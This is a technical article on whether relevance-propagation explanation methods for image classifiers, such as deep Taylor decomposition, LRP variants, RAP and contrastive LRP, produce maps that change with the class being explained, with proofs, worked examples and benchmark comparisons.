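| 3 | (0.532, 0.468) | (0.468, 0.532) | 0.9918 |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.9998 |

The gap in relevance between the two neurons shrinks to 40% of its size in each layer. After five layers, it is about 1% of the total relevance, which is too small to see in a relevance map.

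Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a sequence of non-negative matrices A₁, A₂, A₃, …, with bounded sizes and no zero columns, approaches a limit. If the limit has no zero column and no two columns at right angles, the product A₁A₂A₃… approaches a matrix of rank one.

The proof can be pictured by treating the columns of A₁ as arrows from the origin. None has a negative coordinate, so they all point into the same quadrant, and the space between them forms a cone. Each column of A₁A₂ is a sum of these arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. The columns of A₁A₂A₃ lie inside the narower cone formed by the columns of A₁A₂, and so on. The widest angle between the columns therefore never grows, and the conditions ensure that it converges to zero.

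The lowest layer of a network sets the widest cone of possible maps, and each layer above it can only narrow that cone. The class enters at the top layer, so changing it can only change the map within the narrowest cone.

Two non-negative columns are at right angles only when no row is non-zero in both, which means that the two neurons use completely separate inputs. The matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]] has such columns, and it would keep the two classes in the table apart no matter how many times we multiplied by it.

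Negative entries remove the guarantee. The columns of [[1.2, −0.2], [−0.2, 1.2]] also add up to 1, but the matrix turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1.2). Their cosine similarity falls from 0 to −0.32, so the vectors are further apart than before. A long product of matrices with some negative entries can still converge.

A starting vector with mixed signs can also keep its own direction. In the network from the table, (1, −1) keeps its direction through five layers but shrinks to about 1% of its original length. This can't happen when Deep Taylor decomposition explains a single class, because the relevance it passes down never has mixed signs.

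The theorem doesn't give the number of layers needed for convergence, so Sixt and colleagues simulated matrix chains with the channel sizes of VGG-16. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, even with half their entries set to zero. After seven multiplications, the columns were the same to within rounding error. The simulation treated every convolution filter as covering one position, so it measured mixing between channels but not across the image.

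### The 2020 measurements

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10. They used 200 validation images and five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 paths for CSC. All but two of the methods in the main comparison reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, although how strongly they converged varied.

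| Method | Does its relevance converge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DTD | Yes | All its matrices are non-negative |
| LRP-αβ (α = 1, β = 0) | Yes, among the fastest | Same as the z⁺-rule |
| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | Yes | Its negative entries are too weak to prevent it |
| LRP-αβ (α = 5, β = 4) | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 | Stronger negative entries, but noisier maps |
| LRP-0 | No | Signed contributions, as in gradient times input |
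| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative relevance affect each other |

The z⁺-rule didn't need a deep network to converge. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, its median CSC was already above 0.999999.

The result for α = 2 and β = 1 may surprise users because these maps contain negative relevance. Signed values alone therefore do not guarantee that a map depends on the class.

LRP-0 does not converge because its matrices contain the signed contributions, which make it behave like the gradient. Changing the class can reverse the sign of a neuron's relevance, and lower layers can amplify the difference instead of averaging it away.

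DeepLIFT explains the difference between an image's score and the score of a reference image, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but each can contribute to the other. When a neuron's activation is above its reference value, its positive relevance is the positive relevance passed down from the layer above through positive weights, plus the negative relevance passed down through negative weights.

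Sixt and colleagues tested whether this exchange was why DeepLIFT did not converge. They removed it, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. The modified method was one of the fastest to converge. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than a comparison between whole methods, because only one part of the rule changed. However, numerical problems spoiled the result for the first layers of ResNet-50.

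The study did not test RAP. It suggests that users overlooked the problem for so long because most images in the standard collections show one kind of object, and because it's easy to blame the network instead of the method when a map looks odd.

### Gu and colleagues' earlier explanation

Gu and colleagues had blamed the ReLUs and max-pooling layers. These layers cut off some neurons from relevance based on the image, not the class, so the same neurons can receive relevance whichever class the user chooses. They concluded that this fixed pattern determines the map. They also proved that including the dropped terms of the Taylor expansion leads to the same rules, which ruled out dropping those terms as the cause.

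The rule for sharing relevance explains why different classes get similar maps better than the pattern of inactive neurons does. LRP-0 has the same inactive neurons and pooling choices as the z⁺-rule, yet it doesn't converge. In the worked matrix, every neuron is active and there is no pooling, but the two classes still get almost the same map. Inactive neurons do limit where relevance can go, which may explain why even gradient maps for different classes have something in common, but they don't determine how the active neurons share the relevance.

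### A benchmark that seemed to disagree

In 2022, Arras, Osman and Samek published CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes with questions such as what shape an object has. Because the scenes are artificial, the benchmark includes masks showing which objects matter for each question. Sixt and Landgraf report that the z⁺-rule highlighted the right objects particularly well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the failure found in 2020 might predominate only in networks with very many layers, but the result on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network counts against this.

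Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup to see what the maps depended on. They trained a relation network, which answers questions by comparing pairs of positions in the image, to 93.47% accuracy. They computed 1,000 maps for the correct answer, for a wrong answer of the same type (such as "sphere" instead of "cube"), and for a different question. The highlighted area moved to other objects when they changed the question, but changing the answer made no visible difference.

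Changing the question and changing the answer affect different parts of the calculation. Relation networks attach a summary of the question to every pair of positions before the later layers process them, so a new question changes the activations, which changes the matrices of the z⁺-rule and the direction they converge to. A new answer changes only the vector at the top. A converged map can therefore depend strongly on the question without depending on the answer.

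The wrong-answer test is weaker evidence against these maps than it seems. A network that decides between "cube" and "sphere" has to look at the same object for both, so a good map could highlight that object for either answer. Still, if someone altered the last layer so that the network answered "sphere" instead of "cube", the map would not show the change. An image with a cat and a dog is a better test because the evidence for each class is in a different place.

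### Criticism of the randomisation tests

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, argue that people rely too heavily on tests that randomise a network's weights. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the regions that scored highest in each map and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Several versions of LRP did much better than gradient-based maps on this test, but worse on the randomisation tests.

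Part of this conflict arises because noise lowers SSIM. The rest arises because randomising the top of a network leaves the forward-pass activations below it unchanged. Suppose a random neuron receives a group of large activations and an equal number of activations that are at least ten times smaller. According to Binder and colleagues' formula, the small group has about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the large one. So regions with strong activations will usually dominate the map both before and after randomisation, even if the method works properly.

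Skip connections preserve even more of the original signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the old ones because much of the signal bypassed that layer. A faithful map should therefore hardly change. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but can't rank the methods that pass. Yona and Greenfeld also question the test's logic in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). According to Binder and colleagues, Yona and Greenfeld found that some methods fail because of the chosen task, not because they don't depend on the weights.

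These are good reasons not to choose a method by its SSIM after randomisation. They defend deep Taylor maps less well, because comparing two classes doesn't change the weights, and CSC doesn't use SSIM. Shared activations can justify some similarity between a cat map and a dog map, but not near-identity. The blurring experiment doesn't settle the matter either. The network usually predicts the main object, so a map that always highlights that object would do well.

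In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. One of them, Smooth MPRT, adds noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps before comparing them, so that random speckle cancels out. With 50 noisy copies per image, gradient-based methods did worse than before, while the z⁺-rule hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The smaller gap supports the complaint about noise, but most of the gap remained.

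Their second version, Efficient MPRT, randomises the entire network and uses entropy to measure how much more complex the map becomes. Entropy is higher when the map's values are spread more evenly over their range. No method was consistently best across the networks they tried. Efficient MPRT avoids SSIM, but it can't replace comparing the maps for different classes. A z⁺ map depends heavily on the lower layers, so it could change a great deal when all the weights are randomised and still be the same for every class.

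### The alignment account

Zheng and colleagues offer a different reason for the insensitivity. They argue that rules which filter out negative terms make each layer's relevance line up with its activations. This improves the alignment in the layer below, and so on down until the map resembles the input. This happens even with random weights, so randomising the upper layers changes the map little.

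Their account covers Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad, which discard negative or small values of the gradient. Both are similarly insensitive to the class, but they don't multiply non-negative matrices, so the 2020 theorem doesn't apply to them. A method can therefore become insensitive to the class without rank-one convergence.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to test the two theories against each other. On their reading, rank-one convergence implies that no change to the upper weights can alter the map, while alignment implies that some changes can. They deleted most of the weights instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer and the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content.

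This refutes the claim that the upper layers never matter, but it is weaker evidence against the theorem. Deleting weights can leave neurons with no inputs or no shared inputs, and the theorem covers neither case. Convolutional layers also converge more slowly across the image than within each position. If relevance enters at only a few positions, parts of the map may go dark even though the channels have converged.

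Zheng and colleagues ran another experiment whose result fits both theories. They started the backward pass from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of its non-zero activations. When the starting layer was near the top, the two maps were the same. They present this as evidence against Binder and colleagues' emphasis on large activations, but rank-one convergence would produce the same result, since it makes different starting vectors lead to the same map.

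Both accounts could be partly right. Alignment explains why the shared map looks like the object in the photograph, and rank-one convergence explains why the map doesn't change when it is computed for another class.

### How deep Taylor maps respond to class

All the standard rules of deep Taylor decomposition, including the w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule, produce non-negative matrices, so swapping one for another doesn't remove the problem. It follows from the proof that adding another layer can't widen the range of directions available to the map, for any trained network and any number of layers.

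The theorem guarantees full convergence only for an infinite sequence of layers that meets its conditions. Sixt and colleagues write that DTD converges "necessarily", which overstates the result for a network of fixed depth. The claim that real deep Taylor maps are nearly the same for every class therefore depends on the measurements, which are strong evidence for VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

How much class information remains in another network depends mainly on how its layers mix different parts of the image. A dense layer mixes all positions at once, and VGG-16 has three of them at the top, where the class enters. A convolutional layer mixes only neighbouring positions, and one with 1 × 1 filters doesn't mix positions at all. Suppose a photograph has a cat on one side and a dog on the other, and each layer moves a tenth of the relevance on each side to the other, so that the matrix is [[0.9,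 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]]. After five layers, relevance that started on the cat's side is split 0.66 to 0.34 between the cat's side and the dog's. It would take 21 layers for the two maps to become as similar as they were after five in the earlier example.

Having only one dense layer isn't always enough. ResNet-50 has just one, but its last convolutional layers work on a grid of 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 filters cover most of the image. Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the whole image there too. Montavon and two colleagues seem to have noticed part of the problem earlier. Their tutorial, as Sixt and Landgraf point out, recommended fewer dense layers partly so that relevance would stay connected to the predicted concept.

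A user of deep Taylor maps on a network like VGG-16 should assume the map would look the same for another class unless a direct comparison shows otherwise. The map can still be useful when no second class competes for the same image. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features are predictive and the disease affects the whole brain. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map can show that the network responded to both animals, but not which of them raised the score for "cat".

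## Whether RAP maps depend on the class

Unlike deep Taylor maps, RAP maps contain negative relevance, so the argument against deep Taylor decomposition doesn't automatically apply to RAP. Sixt and colleagues didn't include RAP in their experiments, so the evidence has to come from the tests in the RAP paper, the method's formulas, and a few later papers that used RAP for comparison.

### What RAP's own tests rewarded

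Nam and colleagues evaluated RAP on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. They also used 4,276 other images from ImageNet and 1,449 from Pascal VOC, a collection labelled with 20 kinds of object. People had drawn masks around the objects in both of these sets. The researchers computed every map for the class that the network predicted.

One test was the outside-inside ratio, the average relevance of pixels outside the object divided by the average inside it, so lower is better. With only positive relevance counted, RAP scored 0.341 on VGG-16, against 0.474 for the z⁺-rule. Another test compared the region of positive relevance with the object's mask using intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. RAP's mean score was 62.23% on ImageNet, against 55.78% for the z⁺-rule, and 55.60% on VOC, against 49.82%.

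These are sizeable gains, but the shift may account for part of them. Suppose a map has an average relevance of 10 inside the object and 4 outside, an outside-to-inside ratio of 0.4. Subtracting 2 from every pixel lowers the averages to 8 and 2 and the ratio to 0.25, although the ranking of the pixels is unchanged. RAP shifts the relevance of hidden neurons rather than pixels, so the effect is less direct, but it still makes weak background relevance negative, and a measure that counts only positive values ignores it. A z⁺ map with a cut-off for weak relevance would have been a fairer comparison.

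The third test avoids this objection because it uses only the order of the pixels by relevance. It removes the least relevant pixels first, so with a good map the object is removed last, and it measures how long the network keeps making the right prediction.

None of these tests measures whether the map changes with the class. As with Binder and colleagues' blurring test, a method could score well by always outlining the most prominent object, whatever class the user requests. Such a method would even do well at pixel removal on a photograph of a cat and a dog, since outlining both animals protects whichever one the network predicted.

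*READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, shows the same thing with real scores, using a control that always highlights the centre of the frame. The control ignores the input, the network and the class, so its maps for two classes had a correlation of 1.00, yet it achieved substantial localisation scores.

### What the absolute values remove

The class affects a RAP map through the penultimate neurons' contributions to the class score. Suppose two neurons contribute (3, −2) to the score for "cat" and (−2, 3) to the score for "dog". Both scores are 1, and the contributions point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −12/13, or about −0.92. RAP takes absolute values and rescales them, which gives (0.6, 0.4) for "cat" and (0.4, 0.6) for "dog". These have a cosine similarity of +12/13, so the relevance for the two classes is already very similar before RAP propagates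 it through any hidden layer.

The z⁺-rule would have done better here because it drops the negative contributions. It starts from (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", which have a similarity of zero.

RAP can also erase the difference completely. Suppose one neuron detects fur, another detects cat ears and a third detects a dog's muzzle. Their contributions might be (3, 1, −1) to "cat" and (3, −1, 1) to "dog". Both scores are 3, and RAP gives both classes the same relevances, (1.8, 0.6, 0.6). The two pixel maps are therefore identical, no matter what the lower layers do. They don't show that the ears count for "cat" and against "dog", which is what a user would want to learn from comparing them.

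To estimate roughly how much this matters in a wide layer, suppose the weights for two classes are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The similarity between the two sets of contributions is then close to 0. Keeping only the positive contributions raises it to 1/π (about 0.32), and taking the absolute values of all of them raises it to 2/π (about 0.64). Trained weights aren't independent draws, so a real network will give different numbers, but the calculation suggests that RAP usually starts its backward pass with less class information than deep Taylor decomposition does.

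Taking absolute values changes nothing if one neuron supports "cat" and has no effect on "dog", while another supports "dog" and has no effect on "cat". It causes problems for neurons that count for one class and against the other, which are the most useful neurons for telling the two classes apart.

### Whether the rest survives the lower layers

Below the top, RAP is linear in the relevance it receives, so each layer acts as a matrix. In the small layer used throughout, the matrix is

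M = [[0.9375, 0.7], [0.1875, 0.2], [−0.0625, 0.15], [−0.0625, −0.05]]

Multiplying it by the relevances (2, 3) of neurons A and B gives (3.975, 0.975, 0.325, −0.275), as before. All the negative entries come from the shift. Without it, the matrix would be

[[1, 0.75], [0.25, 0.25], [0, 0.2], [0, 0]]

which has no negative entries at all. Call this the sharing part.

The shift contributes little to the difference between two classes. Suppose all the neurons in a layer have the same negative fraction φ. The excess relevance is then φ times the layer's total. If we scale two classes to have the same total relevance, they have the same excess and get the same shift, which cancels when we subtract one class's relevance from the other's. The difference between the classes therefore passes through the layers only via the sharing part, and a long product of non-negative matrices tends to reduce differences.

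In practice φ varies between neurons, so two classes can get different shifts. But a layer's shift changes the relevance of every active neuron by the same amount, so it cannot raise the relevance of neurons that respond to the cat while lowering that of neurons that respond to the dog.

The rank-one theorem covers non-negative matrices, but RAP's full matrices have negative entries, so the theorem doesn't imply that RAP fails in the same way as the z⁺-rule. RAP might do better because its sharing part passes on 1 + φ units of relevance for every unit it receives, and the shift then subtracts the excess equally from all active neurons. This leaves the difference between two classes up to 1 + φ times as large as it would otherwise be, which works against the flattening.

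The earlier example of a cat on one side of a photograph and a dog on the other shows the two effects competing. All the relevance starts on the cat's side, and each layer moves a fixed share of it across to the other side. Assume that positive and negative contributions mix in the same way, that every neuron has the same φ, and that both sides have equally many active neurons. After five layers, the relevance on the cat's side and the dog's side is:

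| Rule | One tenth crosses in each layer | Three tenths cross in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ | 0.66 and 0.34 | 0.505 and 0.495 |
| RAP, φ = 0.1 | 0.76 and 0.24 | 0.508 and 0.492 |
| RAP, φ = 0.25 | 1 and 0 | 0.516 and 0.484 |
| RAP, φ = 0.4 | 1.38 and −0.38 | 0.528 and 0.472 |

When little relevance crosses, RAP can separate the two animals perfectly, or even exaggerate the contrast. With φ = 0.25 and one tenth crossing, the cat's side first gets 1.125 units and the dog's side 0.125. The shift subtracts 0.125 from each, which restores (1, 0). When three tenths cross, the shift barely improves the separation.

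In an active ReLU neuron without a bias, φ is below one half, so each layer amplifies the difference by a factor of less than 1.5. The dense layers at the top of a VGG network probably shrink it by much more, because each lower neuron adds up small amounts of relevance from all the neurons above, and most of the class differences average out. RAP maps are more likely to depend on the class in a network that is almost entirely convolutional.

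Negative values don't guarantee that a map will distinguish classes better. In the small layer of A and B, suppose one class starts with all its relevance on A and another with all its relevance on B. Their cosine similarity one layer down is 0.76 under LRP-0, 0.95 under the z⁺-rule and 0.96 under RAP, so in this layer RAP makes the classes slightly more alike than the z⁺-rule does, despite its negative entries. The algebra can explain a failure, but measurements are needed to establish how much class information a trained network's RAP map retains.

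### The measurements by Gur and colleagues

The most direct evidence comes from Gur, Ali and Wolf (2020), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*. They gave VGG-19 photographs with two clearly visible objects and made a map for each object's class. RAP produced similar maps for both classes, as did the z⁺-rule. They judged the similarity by eye, from a sample image in the paper and more in its supplement, and reported no similarity score. Gur and Wolf had also worked on RAP.

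They did run a related quantitative test on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The test removes pixels from least to most relevant, measures the network's accuracy as they are removed, and reports the area under the accuracy curve. They ran it with maps for the predicted class and again with maps for the true class. When the network is wrong, a map for the true class should rank the pixels that support the right answer as more relevant, so they are removed later. A method that responds to class should therefore score higher with true-class maps. In the table, *Attribution guided factorization* is their own method, and Grad-CAM is a popular method that produces coarse maps by weighting the activations of the last convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score.

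| Method | Predicted class | True class | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule | 26.8 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| RAP | 38.7 | 38.7 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 | +1.6 |
| Attribution guided factorization | 38.9 | 40.0 | +1.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.4 | 10.5 | +0.1 |

RAP does very well on the ordinary version of the test, scoring higher than Grad-CAM and only 0.2 below the new method. Its score does not improve when it is given the true class to explain.

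These changes are small because most images can't contribute to them. If the network classified an image correctly, the predicted class is the true class, so both runs use the same map. If the network was wrong on a quarter of the images, Grad-CAM's overall gain of 1.6 would be a gain of 6.4 on those images. RAP's overall gain, which is less than 0.1 after allowing for rounding, would be less than 0.4 on them.

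However, a flat score doesn't prove that a method is class-insensitive, even though we would expect one from such a method. Integrated Gradients, in the bottom row, gained only 0.1, but Sixt and colleagues count it among the methods that don't converge. Its maps may well change with the class, but too noisily to protect the right pixels. RAP's flat score and the two-object photographs together make a fairly convincing case against it, since its maps for those photographs looked alike and weren't noise.

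A software bug could also produce a tie if the code ignored the requested class, as PnPXAI's wrapper does. This seems unlikely because one of RAP's developers led the study, but the reported results can't rule it out.

Gur and colleagues also ran a segmentation test on Pascal VOC, using a classifier that can assign several labels to one image, and made a map for every label with a probability above 0.5. RAP's mean average precision, which measures how well the relevance ranks object pixels above the others, was 39.6, behind Grad-CAM at 41.7 and the new method at 45.9. On single-label ImageNet photographs, RAP had come second with 73.7. RAP seems to have ranked lower on VOC because it highlights the wrong object, but the z⁺-rule has the same weakness and scored 40.8 there, so insensitivity to class can't be the whole reason.

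Another result in the same paper suggests that the class could affect RAP maps in ResNet-50. To explain networks trained without labels, the researchers found the most similar other image and subtracted its features before choosing which output to explain. This changes what enters at the top of the backward pass. It raised RAP's pixel-removal score from 34.5 to 37.2 for one ResNet-50 and from 34.8 to 37.4 for another. The order of the pixels must have changed, so some information from the top does reach a RAP map in ResNet-50. Subtracting a neighbour's features isn't the same as replacing "cat" with "dog", so we can't tell how large an effect an ordinary change of class would have. But this is a reason not to extend the VGG-19 result to every architecture.

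*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, which Gur and Wolf also co-wrote, uses the same comparison of predicted and true classes. It lists RAP among several variants of relevance propagation and remarks that some of them ignore the class in practice, but it doesn't add a measurement of RAP.

### What RAP's successor shows

RAP's other three developers, Nam, Choi and Lee, reached the same conclusion in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation* (2020). They praise RAP for separating objects from background but write that it "is not distinguishable among the predicted classes". This is a remark attached to a figure with example images, not a measurement. Still, each of RAP's five authors has now signed a paper describing it as insensitive to class. Each of those papers introduced a replacement, which gave its authors a reason to stress RAP's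 faults, but developers seldom have a reason to invent faults in their own earlier work.

Their explanation is that strongly activated neurons always get most of the relevance, whichever class it comes from. The network can also recognise one object without suppressing another, so the dog's neurons stay active when the user asks about the cat. This fits the algebra, since RAP's sharing part distributes relevance according to activations and weights that don't depend on the class being explained.

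Relative sectional propagation (RSP) changes the start of the backward pass so that other classes, called "hostile" classes, count as opponents.

1. For the target class and for each hostile class, RSP computes a map at the last convolutional layer. It multiplies each activation by the average gradient of its channel, sets negative products to zero and scales the largest value to 1.
2. It multiplies the target's map by the number of hostile classes and subtracts their maps from it. Positive values now favour the target, and negative values favour its rivals.
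3. At each position, it adds up the values over all channels and deletes every value whose sign differs from the sign of the sum. The researchers call this purging.
4. It rescales the result so that the positive values add up to twice as much as the negative ones, ignoring sign.
5. It passes the positive and negative relevance down by influence, with a uniform shift as in RAP, and purges again at each layer. The lowest layer uses the zᴮ-rule.

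For example, suppose two channels at one position have the values (0.9, 0.2) for "person" and (0.3, 0.5) for "dog". The difference is (0.6, −0.3), which sums to 0.3, so RSP deletes the −0.3 and keeps (0.6, 0), leaving only evidence for "person" at that position.

On VGG-16, starting at the last convolutional layer also prevents the relevance rules from averaging away class information in the three dense layers. Gradients carry the information through those layers instead.

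Removing the purging step also provides indirect evidence about RAP. When Nam, Choi and Lee left it out while explaining "person" against "dog" on ResNet-50, the dog's region was clearly negative at first, but the gap between positive and negative relevance shrank as relevance was propagated back toward the input. Irrelevant parts such as the corners of the image became negative instead of the dog. A class difference can therefore fade in the convolutional layers even when the classes start out much better separated than in RAP. The evidence is only indirect because RSP's sharing rule isn't identical to RAP's.

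RSP's main evaluation uses images from Pascal VOC 2007 and COCO 2014, which often contain several kinds of object. The pointing game counts how often the pixel with the highest relevance falls on an object of the class being explained. A class-insensitive map has its peak in the same place whichever class is being explained, so when objects of two classes are apart, the peak can fall on only one of them. The table gives the percentage of hits over all labels, followed by the percentage on a subset of difficult images. Excitation Backprop uses the z⁺-rule.

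| Network and images | Excitation Backprop | RSP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, VOC | 73.5, difficult 52.0 | 84.9, difficult 71.2 | 86.6, difficult 74.0 |
| ResNet-50, VOC | 78.5, difficult 62.3 | 85.9, difficult 74.9 | 90.3, difficult 82.3 |
| VGG-16, COCO | 37.7, difficult 30.4 | 54.0, difficult 47.9 | 57.3 on ResNet-50; 54.2 here, difficult 49.0 |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 43.7, difficult 37.4 | 55.8, difficult 50.4 | 57.3, difficult 52.3 |

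RSP beats Excitation Backprop everywhere, and by more on the difficult images. But the comparison leaves out RAP, so it doesn't show how much RSP improved on its predecessor at finding the right object. RAP appears only in a separate test on the 4,276 ImageNet masks, where its overlap was 59.46% and RSP's was 60.81%. RAP's score there was 2.77 points below the 62.23% reported in its own paper, possibly because the pretrained networks differed, and that gap is larger than RSP's 1.35-point gain. ImageNet masks also mostly test whether a map covers the main object.

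### Measuring it directly

Nobody seems to have published a similarity score for the RAP maps of two classes, although such tests are now routine for newer methods. *READ* correlates the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up, then repeats the test with a random class. *CASE* (2025) takes the top 5% of pixels in the maps for the two highest-scoring classes and measures how many they share. Correlation suits RAP better because the top 5% leaves out the map's negative values.

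The choice of classes matters as much as the measure. *CASE* found that Grad-CAM's maps for the top two classes were hard to tell apart by eye, while Gur and colleagues found that Grad-CAM clearly picked out the target in photographs with two objects. Both results can be right, because the second-ranked class is often similar to the predicted one, such as another breed of dog, and the evidence for both may lie in the same pixels.

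For RAP, it would also help to record the similarity at several points on the way down, starting with the penultimate contributions before and after taking absolute values. A jump at that step means class information was lost at the top, while a gradual rise through the dense or convolutional layers points to the sharing rule. The starting vectors should come from real classes. CSC normally uses random vectors with mixed signs, but RAP's relevance for a single class has only one sign when it leaves the top, so random vectors could make RAP look more responsive to the class than it is. Running the z⁺-rule and LRP-0 on the same photographs would provide a comparison for RAP's results.

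Class dependence also matters in medical imaging, because a chest X-ray can show more than one abnormality and a doctor may need a map of the evidence for just one of them. *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks in Medical Diagnosis* (2021) applied RAP to chest X-rays and reported that RAP and LRP performed more reliably than the widely used class activation maps.

On VGG-style networks, RAP maps are most likely insensitive to class. The maps for two objects look similar, the pixel-removal score stayed at 38.7, and RAP's first step discards the signs that separate one class from another. For ResNet-50 the question is open, though the features experiment suggests that the maps may depend more on the class. Until someone measures this, a RAP map is good evidence of which regions strongly influenced the network, but not of which class they influenced.

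## How to make a relevance map more specific to a class

A user whose map failed the two-class comparison can change either the relevance that starts the backward pass or the rules that propagate it. Changing the starting relevance is easier because the rest of the code stays the same. It works by subtracting one class's map from another's. If the maps for "zebra" and "elephant" are nearly the same, this removes what they share and leaves the part that depends on the class.

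### Starting with the rival classes

Gu and colleagues called their version contrastive LRP. It makes one map R for the target class and another, R_dual, for its opposite, such as "non-zebra", and keeps the positive part of the difference:

R_contrast = max(0, R − R_dual)

Gu and colleagues built the opposite of the target class in two ways. One spreads the target's score evenly over all the other classes. The other starts from the target but reverses the sign of its weights in the last layer. In both cases, the maps for the target and its opposite have the same total relevance, so they need no rescaling before the subtraction. Gu and colleagues wanted to avoid rescaling by the largest value because a single noisy pixel can determine that value.

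Sixt and colleagues give a different formula for contrastive LRP, in which the second map starts from the scores of the competing classes and each map is divided by its sum. This formula is riskier because some competing classes have negative scores and the sum can come close to zero.

Spreading the penalty evenly treats every rival alike, whether or not the network considered it. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* weights the rivals by their probabilities instead. If p_t is the target's probability and p_n that of another class, the starting relevances are

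R_t = p_t (1 − p_t) for the target, and R_n = −p_t p_n for every other class.

These starting values are the gradients of the target class's probability with respect to each class score. They add up to zero, as they do in contrastive LRP.

For example, suppose a network with three classes gives "zebra" a score of 4 and a probability of 0.5, and the user asks about the zebra.

| | Zebra | Elephant | Banjo |
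|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Start, ordinary LRP | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Start, contrastive LRP | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Start, softmax-gradient LRP | 0.25 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| Contrastive LRP, target scaled to 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP, target scaled to 1 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Now suppose the last layer sends half of the zebra's relevance to a neuron for stripes and half to one for legs. It sends half of the elephant's to a trunk neuron and half to the same leg neuron, and all of the banjo's to a neuron for strings. From the scaled starts, the penultimate layer receives:

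| | Stripes | Legs | Trunk | Strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive LRP | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Legs don't help to tell a zebra from an elephant, and softmax-gradient LRP removes more of their relevance than contrastive LRP does. Contrastive LRP puts its largest penalty on the banjo's strings, although the network gave the banjo class a very low probability. The difference between the two methods grows with the number of classes. Contrastive LRP splits its penalty equally among the other classes, so each gets only a 999th of it when there are 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet. A feature that only zebras and elephants shared would then keep 99.9% of its relevance.

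Softmax-gradient LRP can fail numerically when the target's probability is very close to 1. Single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, rounds a probability above roughly 0.99999997 to exactly 1. The target then starts at zero while the rivals keep their tiny negative values, so clipping the result leaves a blank map. It's safer to start the target at 1 and each rival at −p_n / (1 − p_t), calculated as a softmax over the rivals alone. This gives the same map except for its brightness.

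Contrastive excitation backpropagation changes the rule in the last layer instead. If c_i is the contribution of penultimate neuron i to the target's score, with positive part c_i⁺ and negative part c_i⁻, the neuron receives

R_i = c_i⁺ / Σ_k c_k⁺ − |c_i⁻| / Σ_k |c_k⁻|

and the z⁺-rule takes over below. In the earlier example of neurons for fur, cat ears and a dog's muzzle, the contributions were (3, 1, −1) to "cat" and (3, −1, 1) to "dog". This rule turns them into (0.75, 0.25, −1) and (0.75, −1, 0.25), with a cosine similarity of only 0.04, whereas RAP gave both classes the same relevance. If the z⁺-rule handles the last layer, contrastive LRP with reversed weights gives the same values multiplied by the class score, before it clips the map.

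Both methods share a fault with LRP-αβ, since the total negative relevance is fixed however weak the evidence against the class was.

All these methods take one or two backward passes. Gu and colleagues needed 30 seconds to compute each LRP map on VGG-16 with the original CPU software, and 0.18 seconds after they rewrote it for a GPU. The time needed for a second pass is therefore no longer a reason to avoid contrastive methods.

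### What the tests of contrast measured

In photographs of zebras and elephants, both versions of contrastive LRP highlighted only the animal whose class Gu and colleagues chose to explain, even when there were two herds. Across many images with several objects, they report that the maps always changed with the class but did not make sense for every class. Maps for similar classes remained similar.

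They also masked a 9 × 9 patch around the most relevant pixel in each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured how far the activation of the true class fell.

| Method | Average drop, AlexNet | Average drop, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, score spread over other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
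| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrast increased the drop by up to 29% on AlexNet but by only about 5% on VGG-16. However, the test is a poor measure of class specificity, since Guided Backpropagation, which is insensitive to the class, had the best result on VGG-16. The zebra photographs are better evidence, though Gu and colleagues judged them by eye.

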